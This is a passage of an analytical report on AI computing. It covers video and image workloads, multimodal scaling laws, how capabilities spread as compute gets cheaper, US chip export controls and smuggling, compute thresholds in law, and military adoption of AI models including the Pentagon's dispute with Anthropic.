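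operations = 2Pn + 2Ldn²

Here d is the number of values that each layer uses to compare two tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a d of 4,096, the two terms are equal at about 61,000 tokens, or eight minutes of the small video. The next table gives the operations in trillions and the shortest time an H100 would need to do them at its peak 16-bit speed.

| Length of video | Tokens | Cache | Operations with parameters | Operations for attention | Shortest reading time |
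|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7,800 | 1.0 GB | 125 | 16 | 0.14 s |
| 10 minutes | 78,000 | 10 GB | 1,250 | 1,600 | 2.9 s |
| 60 minutes | 468,000 | 61 GB | 7,500 | 57,000 | 66 s |

An hour of video needs 60 times as much memory as a minute but about 460 times as much arithmetic. A vision encoder like Qwen3-VL's would increase the number of operations that involve parameters by about a fifth.

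Memory capacity is the first hard limit for a service that answers questions about videos. The parameters take up 16 GB of the H100's 80 GB, which leaves room for one video of just over an hour or about 62 one-minute videos. With 62 users, the most that fit, the chip does only about 62 operations for each byte of parameters it reads, far below the 295 needed to keep its arithmetic units busy. A GB300, with 288 GB, would have room for about 266 users. For a job with very short answers, such as flagging surveillance footage, arithmetic speed matters most because reading the video takes up nearly all the time.

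The model may limit input length more than the chip does. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 262,144 tokens at once, or about 34 minutes of video at these settings.

### Saving tokens

Merging pairs of video frames halves the token count but loses information. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) reports that models that do this treat the two frames almost identically and add them together, like a double exposure. Encoding every frame separately at full resolution doubled the token count and raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points on three models. Qwen3-VL gained 1.15 points from separate frames even with the same token count, so some of the loss can be avoided without extra tokens.

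Software can also skip parts of a video. Gemini has a mode that lets the model choose which segments to load and whether to use the frames, sound or transcript. PPC Land reports that this cuts token use by up to 88%. At best, the same memory could hold about eight times as many videos, a larger gain than moving from an H100 to a GB300.

Models so far make little use of the repetition in video. In *Good Memory Has ECC*, Berman and Deng (2026) gave models long streams of symbols, either as text or as one letter per video frame, and asked whether a short sequence had appeared. Several models remembered predictable text better than random text, but the models generally did not remember predictable video any better than random video. An hour of footage from a fixed camera in an empty corridor takes as many tokens as an hour of a football match, and the model may not remember it any better.

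### Generating images

Qwen3-VL can process images but outputs only text. An image generator such as FLUX.1, which MLPerf uses as a training test, turns a written prompt into an image. Some newer models can both interpret and generate images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict text token by token and produce images by diffusion, the method behind most image generators.

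Diffusion starts from random noise and refines the whole image in repeated passes. During training, the software mixes a real image with noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × image

The value of t varies between 0 and 1, and the model learns to predict the difference between the image and the noise. Generation starts from pure noise (t = 0). At each step, the model predicts this difference for every part of the image at once, and the software moves the image a short distance in that direction. Tong and colleagues use 25 steps. A separate network then converts the result into pixels.

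This puts a very different load on a chip than writing text does. The table compares the two for one user of an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, assuming 16-bit numbers and leaving out attention, which adds little to the load.

| | Write 1,024 tokens of text | Generate an image of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the model | 1,024 | 25 |
| Parameters read from memory | 16.4 TB | 0.4 TB |
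| Operations | 16 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Operations per byte | 1 | 1,024 |
| Shortest time | 4.9 s | 0.41 s |

The image takes 25 times as much arithmetic but a twelfth of the time, because the chip uses the parameters for all 1,024 tokens each time it reads them. Arithmetic speed limits generation even with a single user. Many generators also make each prediction twice, with and without the prompt, which doubles the arithmetic but makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

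A new chip therefore speeds up text and image generation by different amounts. Rubin can write text for one user 2.4 times as fast as a GB200 but would generate an image only 1.6 times as fast. Nvidia measured a similar gain, 1.5-fold over the GB300, in training FLUX.1. The GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic could speed up image generation if the images still look good at that precision. Operators also save less by serving many users together than they do with text, because generating images for one user already keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy.

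Video takes even more computation if the generator refines a whole clip at once, because every pass then compares each token with all the others. For the 78,000 tokens in the ten-minute example above, 25 passes would take an H100 almost two minutes, while only reading them would take about three seconds.

### Scaling laws for text and images together

Tong and colleagues also measured how a developer should divide a larger training budget between parameters and training tokens. They trained models of different sizes from scratch on text, images and video, and found the best number of both at each amount of compute. Both numbers grow as powers of compute. In an ordinary model, the exponents for text were 0.47 for parameters and 0.53 for tokens, close to an even split. For images they were 0.37 and 0.63. With ten times the compute, the best text model would have about 3 times as many parameters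 and train on 3.4 times as many tokens, while the best image model would have 2.3 times as many parameters and train on 4.3 times as many tokens.

A single model can't follow the scaling rules for both text and images. By one estimate, the ratio of image data to text data that a model needs grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, so a developer would have to train too little on images or too much on text. Mixture-of-experts models reduce this conflict. Their exponents for the amount of training data (D) were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images, which narrowed the gap from 0.10 to 0.05.

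Other studies report different results for images. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports exponents of 0.526 for model size (N) and 0.473 for training data (D), which slightly favour larger models over more data. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) finds an even split between model size and data for text and images, and favours larger models only for sound. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) is closer to Tong and colleagues, since its models needed relatively more tokens as the share of images and other non-text data rose. The results may differ partly because Tong and colleagues measured errors in generating images, whereas the models in the 2025 paper took in images but wrote only text.

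The studies agree that error falls predictably as compute grows. In the 2025 study, doubling compute cut the loss by about 3%, almost exactly what GPT-3's developers had found for text, using a formula that does not separate out irreducible error. Tong and colleagues also found that learning images barely harmed a model's performance on text. But their comparisons stop at about 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so their figures for very large models are extrapolated far beyond the data.

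### Convincing pictures and unreliable vision

Image generators have improved so much that most people can hardly recognise their output. Emberson and Das (2026), in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, found that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, and guessed right half the time, they recognised 42% of the early images and 8% of the recent ones. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found that participants in an online quiz correctly classified real and generated images 62% of the time, across about 287,000 judgements.

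The fall from 71% to 54% is consistent with more compute producing better generators, but better data and methods could also have caused it. Further compute can achieve little on this measure, because people's accuracy is only four points above chance. Faster chips could still make convincing images cheaper to produce, or extend the same quality to long videos.

Results on tests of visual understanding are less impressive. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.

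Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. That share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image, but questions with images also produced, on average, at least twice as many wrong answers as questions with text alone. People showed the opposite pattern in a larger set of candidate questions, where they were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, also found that models were consistently weak at visual tasks that people find easy.

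More reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 6,616 reasoning tokens per question at high effort, compared with 29 at low effort. The extra tokens raised its consistency score, the share of groups with all 16 answers correct, from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. This is probably because the model reasons about the tokens it receives from the encoder, so longer reasoning can't recover a detail missing from those tokens, such as the steam above a mug.

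The test is somewhat biased toward poor results because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. They relied on another AI model to sort the errors by cause, though a second one largely agreed with it. They also gave the models no tools. An agent that can crop and enlarge part of an image can use extra compute to get new visual information, so it might gain more than these models did.

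The results for generation and understanding are compatible because the tasks differ. Many different pictures could convince a viewer, but a question about mugs has one right answer. The results show that reasoning tokens are a poor use of compute for vision, but other uses of compute may still help. Newer models did much better on the vision questions than their predecessors. The consistency score rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those gains are much larger than the three points that Gemini 4 Carbon gained from more than 200 times as many reasoning tokens. Kelly and colleagues don't report how much compute went into training each version, so better data may explain much of the improvement.

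## Who gains access as computing gets cheaper

Cheaper computing lets more developers build models that only the richest companies could afford a few years earlier, and it lets the richest companies build more capable ones. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Governments try to slow or monitor the spread of advanced models with export controls on chips and legal thresholds on training compute, and each new chip generation changes what those rules cover.

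### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how money turns into AI performance in two steps:

compute = f_h(dollars)

performance = f_a(compute)

The function f_h gives the number of operations that a sum of money buys, so it improves with the price-performance of chips. The function f_a gives the performance that a developer gets from those operations, such as a lower prediction error, so it improves with algorithms. As either function improves, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year, which helps the largest spenders as well (the performance effect).

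The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall very fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching its performance for a tenth of the price.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. The table shows what the same result would cost later under three assumptions about algorithms, if price-performance keeps growing 49% a year.

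| Years from now | Better chips only | Chips, and algorithms 3 times better each year | Chips, and algorithms 10 times better each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $67 million | $22 million | $6.7 million |
| 2 | $45 million | $5 million | $450,000 |
| 3 | $30 million | $1.1 million | $30,000 |

A developer with $1 million would have to wait more than 11 years to repeat the run if only chips improved, but about three years if algorithms also improved threefold a year. The last column uses the best guess from the review of algorithmic progress described earlier. The forecast depends heavily on this rate, which nobody knows well. The small developer may have to wait longer than the table shows, because some algorithms save the most compute in large training runs. The cost covers only the final run, not staff, data or failed experiments.

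A developer that still spends $100 million also gets the equivalent of 89 times as much compute after three years in the middle case. If a tenfold increase adds about 9 points on the ECI, as it did for Meta's Llama models, this developer and the one with $1 million each gain about 18 points. By the time the small developer reaches the large one's old level, the large one is about 18 points ahead.

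That result assumes that budgets stay the same and everyone gets the same improvements, but the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. If only the large developer raised its spending at that rate, its lead would grow from 18 points to about 33 in three years. Pilz and colleagues add that leading companies may keep their best algorithms secret, and that a small lead can be worth a lot where models compete directly, as in trading.

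A lead shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth paying for. Image generators may be close to a ceiling on realism.

Under the model, the largest spenders usually find dangerous capabilities first and others follow. At the rates in the middle column, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would follow about 18 months later. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this delay a critical period, in which the leader can warn governments and use its stronger AI model to build defences. They note that some specialised models, including ones that could aid bioweapon development, may never have needed much compute, so the largest companies might not discover those dangers first.

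### The "meek models" argument

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson at MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will eventually let a developer with a small, fixed budget come close to the frontier. A research brief on the paper, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), describes their comparison of two developers who start with $1,000 each. One keeps spending $1,000 on each new model, while the other raises its spending 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

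The corrected Chinchilla formula roughly approximates the result. A dollar initially buys about 10¹⁷ operations. If algorithms double the value of each operation every eight months and chips double the operations per dollar every two years, a dollar buys four times as much effective compute each year. The table shows the reducible error, the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's reducible error | Reducible error with $1,000 | Gap |
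|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $47,000 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 5 | $605,000 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 10 | $366 million | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The gap in loss widens for about three years and then narrows, because about 1.8 of the loss is irreducible and the leader has little else left to remove. After ten years, the leader spends 366,000 times as much for a loss only 0.06 lower.

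On the ECI, the same two developers would be about 50 points apart, because capability on that scale has risen with the logarithm of compute and their spending differs 366,000-fold. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond what their data support, but they show where the two sides disagree. Small spenders catch up if usefulness depends on the absolute gap in loss, but not if it depends on the logarithm of compute.

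The MIT team has some evidence for convergence. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, their model predicts little difference between the two developers at first, then a large one, then almost none. They concede that the final narrowing may reflect the test's ceiling, so they also consider how much text a user would have to read to tell the two models apart, which grows as the gap in loss shrinks. The cheap model might soon be good enough for someone asking short questions. Small differences are more likely to matter for an AI agent that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task.

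They also find diminishing returns when models use more compute at run time, which fits the small gains of OpenAI's Pro models. But they are unsure whether their argument holds for direct competition between models, or for models trained on synthetic or specially chosen data, which could learn to do more than imitate people. These are large exceptions in 2026, because frontier developers now rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

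### How far open-weight models lag

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag in a particular field, such as cyber operations, can differ from this average.

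So far this fits the model of Pilz and colleagues better than the meek models argument, since the followers keep advancing but have not closed the gap. However, about eight months is too short to refute a prediction of convergence over many years, and the MIT team expects the gap to widen before it narrows.

The comparison is a poor test of small budgets because the developers of the best open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Nvidia, are large or well-funded companies. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points, closing an 8-point gap takes almost eight times as much compute. A follower with a fixed budget would need about 16 months to close that gap at the rates in the middle column of the cost table. Open-weight developers closed it in four months, so they probably also raised their spending, found better methods of their own or trained on the output of stronger models.

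### Training a model and running one

Once a developer releases a model's parameters, other people can use its capabilities without paying for the training. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. At $28,000 each, Epoch AI's price for 2024, those chips would have cost about $460 million. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 405 GB and fits on eight H100s, which would have cost $224,000. A university department or a criminal group could afford to buy those eight chips, or rent them for a few days.

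Releasing a model's weights spreads its capabilities much faster than falling training costs do. Heim and Pilz point out that release is also irreversible. A company can watch how customers use a model and cut some of them off if it offers the model only through its own service, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Running a model at large scale is still expensive. By the earlier memory calculation, a server with eight H100s has memory for about 32 Kimi K2.6 agents with long histories, while a rack of 72 GB300s has memory for about 4,500. Open weights let a small group run the same model as a large company, but not as many copies or at the same speed. A new hardware generation may widen this gap in scale between rich and poor users, because the largest buyers get the newest racks first.

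### How US rules define a restricted chip

The US government has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The first rules covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose links are slower. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules.

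Since that revision, the strictest category has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without the density threshold, a company could get around the limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19, so it exceeds both thresholds. A looser category starts at a TPP of 2,400.

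Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. The rules at the time did not limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more than the H100 has. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, again leaving out the users' caches.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Shortest time per token, one user | Shortest time per token, 512 users |
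|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 4.0 ms | 55 ms |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 ms | 8.3 ms |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | 3.3 ms | 8.3 ms |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. It would take almost seven times as long to train a model, but it can generate text for a single user faster. Epoch AI puts its arithmetic performance per dollar at 0.32 of the H100's, which implies a price of about $12,000. At that price, H20s provided about two and a half times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as H100s, so their advantage in generating text was even larger per dollar.

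According to Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about $18 billion on H20s from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly spending dropped from $4.4 billion to $0.2 billion during 2025, after the US government began to require a licence for the chip. By then, reasoning models had made inference, which the H20 handles well, much more important.

### The rules for China in December 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, loosened the rules for chips up to the level of the H200 and added a limit on memory bandwidth. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a second rule that took effect on November 19 and tightened control over data centres abroad.

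| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Export from the US to China of a chip with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | BIS reviews each application, subject to conditions |
| Export to China of a faster chip, such as any Blackwell or Rubin chip in this report's first table | BIS normally refuses |
| Export of a controlled chip to a Chinese company's site in another country | BIS normally refuses |
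| Supply of controlled chips to a data centre anywhere that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total | The supplier needs a licence |
| Export of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | The exporter needs a licence, unless the buyer qualifies as a US-based company |

To qualify for a case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, and shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring it into the US and pay a 25% tariff before sending it to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

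BIS (2026) stated in guidance dated May 31 that exporters already needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies, including those outside China. The limit on rented computing, however, is new, and data centres that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

The limit of 12 million TPP is low by frontier standards, and the number of chips it allows depends on the generation. A data centre could rent Chinese customers about 760 H100s, 200 GB300s or 86 Rubin chips (little more than one rack). It could instead rent them about 5,070 H20s, which together have eight times the memory bandwidth of the 760 H100s. BIS added a bandwidth limit for direct sales in January, but the limit for data centres again uses TPP alone.

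### Approved chips and delivered chips

A US export licence has not been enough to get AI chips into China. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips there, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The committee objects that the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. If all the approved chips were H200s, together they would have more than half the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre.

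In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology, allowed the first deliveries in August. Even then, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

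Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. It has since stopped shipping them and has not explained why. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne.

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Huawei

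Chinese developers also get access to restricted chips in ways the licence figures don't show. Smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Renting remote access was often legal before November, so this share is not an estimate of smuggling alone.

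The best public evidence of smuggling comes from trade statistics. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers would create such a gap if they hid the destination from Malaysian customs.

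Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They note that China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the estimate, sells data on chip shipments and keeps some of its evidence private. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

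In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and company data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. One importer in the report had bought $4.6 billion worth of hardware. This matches Grunewald's description of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also smuggled chips.

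Rented computing may be the largest source. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, estimates that China remotely uses foreign computing equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came three weeks before the November rule. Since then, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the US and use them from abroad.

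Huawei is China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. Huawei plans to narrow the gap by linking far more chips into each system and improving its software, but Somala and Bye think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. Its capacity is roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's.

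### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the export controls can point out that Nvidia and AMD applied to sell almost four times as many chips to China as BIS approved, so Chinese customers apparently wanted many more than they could get. The controls also limit Huawei, which cannot freely buy the best chipmaking equipment. A chip shortage affects running AI agents as well as training models. A GB300 can hold about 16 times as many long-running agents in memory as an H100, so a country without Blackwell chips needs far more hardware to run the same number. Heim and Pilz see limits on access to compute as a way to "buy time" before dangerous capabilities spread, though not as a permanent barrier.

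Critics of the export controls also have good evidence. If almost half of China's AI computing power comes from smuggled and rented chips, China has gotten around the controls on a large scale. DeepSeek trained a competitive model on export-limited H800s, and Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, which were only months behind the frontier. The controls may also have made Beijing more determined to replace Nvidia, whose licensed chips it now keeps out. According to the MIT brief, if cheap models catch up, limits on hardware will not be enough, and governments may have to regulate data and algorithms too.

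These arguments concern different outcomes. There is strong evidence that China has much less computing power than the US, but only weak evidence that this has kept Chinese models far behind. Beijing's own import limits are now part of the reason for the shortage. The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from reaching a given capability soon after US companies. This short lag does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without them. The controls probably have a larger effect on how many copies of a model Chinese users can run.

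### Thresholds on training compute

Some laws require extra oversight of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added export controls on the parameters of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but BIS removed these controls in November 2026.

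Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per hour, so reaching the EU's line takes:

10²⁵ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) = about 7 million H100-hours

Meta's 16,384 H100s could cross the threshold in 18 days. The table shows what a developer would need to cross it in 90 days with other chips, assuming the same utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic. The costs cover only the chips and are derived from Epoch AI's price-performance data.

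| Chip | Chip-hours | Chips for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 22 million | 10,300 | $130 million |
| H100 | 7.0 million | 3,250 | $85 million |
| GB200 | 2.8 million | 1,290 | $48 million |
| Rubin | 1.7 million | 800 | no public price |

From the A100 to the GB200, the number of chips needed fell by 88% and their total cost by about 63%. With Rubin, 11 or 12 racks would be enough. A developer could also rent the chips for three months instead of buying them. As a result, a fixed compute threshold that once applied to a handful of the richest companies now covers more and more developers. At the other extreme, Colossus 2 could in principle do 10²⁵ operations in less than five hours.

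Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let capable models fall below the EU's threshold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations to train today will need less than 4 × 10²³ in three years. This has already happened on a smaller scale. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the threshold to train, while DeepSeek-V3 took only a third of it and scores slightly higher on the ECI. Training compute is also a poor measure of how long a model can reason once it is running. The AI Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable.

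Pilz and colleagues give a reason to keep such thresholds despite these flaws: new dangers are likely to appear first in the largest training runs. Legislators would have to raise the thresholds as chips improve to keep them from covering many ordinary models. The higher thresholds would not cover later developers who reach the same capability with a fraction of the compute.

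## Military use: data centres, classified networks and onboard chips

About 80,000 people in the US Department of Defense used generative AI at the start of 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million had used the department's own AI portal. Cheaper computing helped make that growth affordable, but chip shortages were seldom the main obstacle. Security approval and a contract dispute delayed several models the military wanted. Spy agencies did lack the newest chips, mainly because they had not paid for data centres that could power and cool them. Drones face physical limits, though a chip from 2017 is fast enough for some of their tasks.

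### How a commercial model reaches a military network

A commercial model has to meet four conditions before soldiers can use it on secret documents.

1. **Approved cloud.** The model runs in a cloud that the Pentagon has authorised for a certain kind of data. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers classified data, and level 7 covers top secret data, as DefenseScoop (2026) explains.
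2. **Security accreditation.** Officials test the product and give it authority to operate and to connect to a network. The company also needs a security clearance.
3. **Separate hardware.** Classified networks never connect to the public internet, so the cloud provider has to install chips in physically separate data centres. It can't move spare commercial capacity to secret work when demand rises.
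4. **Contract terms.** The developer and the military agree on what the military may do with the model.

The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude was approved for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Military users accessed a special version, Claude Gov, through partner companies' platforms.

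NATO faces similar obstacles. RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) describes the compliance burden across the alliance as "incredibly high" and notes that members disagree about what counts as a "sovereign" cloud. These disagreements delay purchases and lead members to invest in separate systems.

Accreditation doesn't solve every security problem. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) describes "kind of a Catch-22", in which a model trained on secret files could reveal them to users who aren't cleared to see them, but may be of little use without that training.

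### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched its generative AI portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 for about 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, both approved for Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). People use ChatGPT there for planning, logistics, policy and administration, not for secret work.

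The Pentagon had announced in February that it was adding ChatGPT, so users waited more than six months. Security testing took up part of that time, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Frontier models have recently gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or almost 8 points in six and a half months. Doubling training compute adds only about 3 points. A slow approval can therefore deprive a military user of more capability than a new chip generation provides.

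About 500,000 people now use GenAI.mil almost every day, a senior official told Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. But frequent use doesn't mean that the tools work as well as commercial ones. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that another official, who pays for Claude at home, said 20 minutes with Claude accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not read an inbox, that other software could not call its models, and that users could not build agents.

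The complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which reports hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal in the portal's first five months. That count may include simple saved instructions as well as software that carries out whole tasks. One person's experience is weak evidence about 1.7 million users, but all three complaints concern software and permissions, which faster chips would not fix.

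Computing capacity could become the next obstacle. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said "We don't have the capacity" and added that industry had the same problem. He wants staff to choose models of the right size for each task, which would reduce running costs.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to have its models on classified military networks. The company's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

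In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of them and kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. In late February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On March 6, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

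Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's reasons, as the appeal court described them:

- Anthropic would not allow all lawful uses.
- It could change the model's guardrails and parameters.
- One of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

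Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the two restrictions by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had no way to see how the military used Claude and no technical means of enforcing its terms. In September, the appeal court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. It held that a company can pose a supply chain risk by controlling how a product works, whatever its motives.

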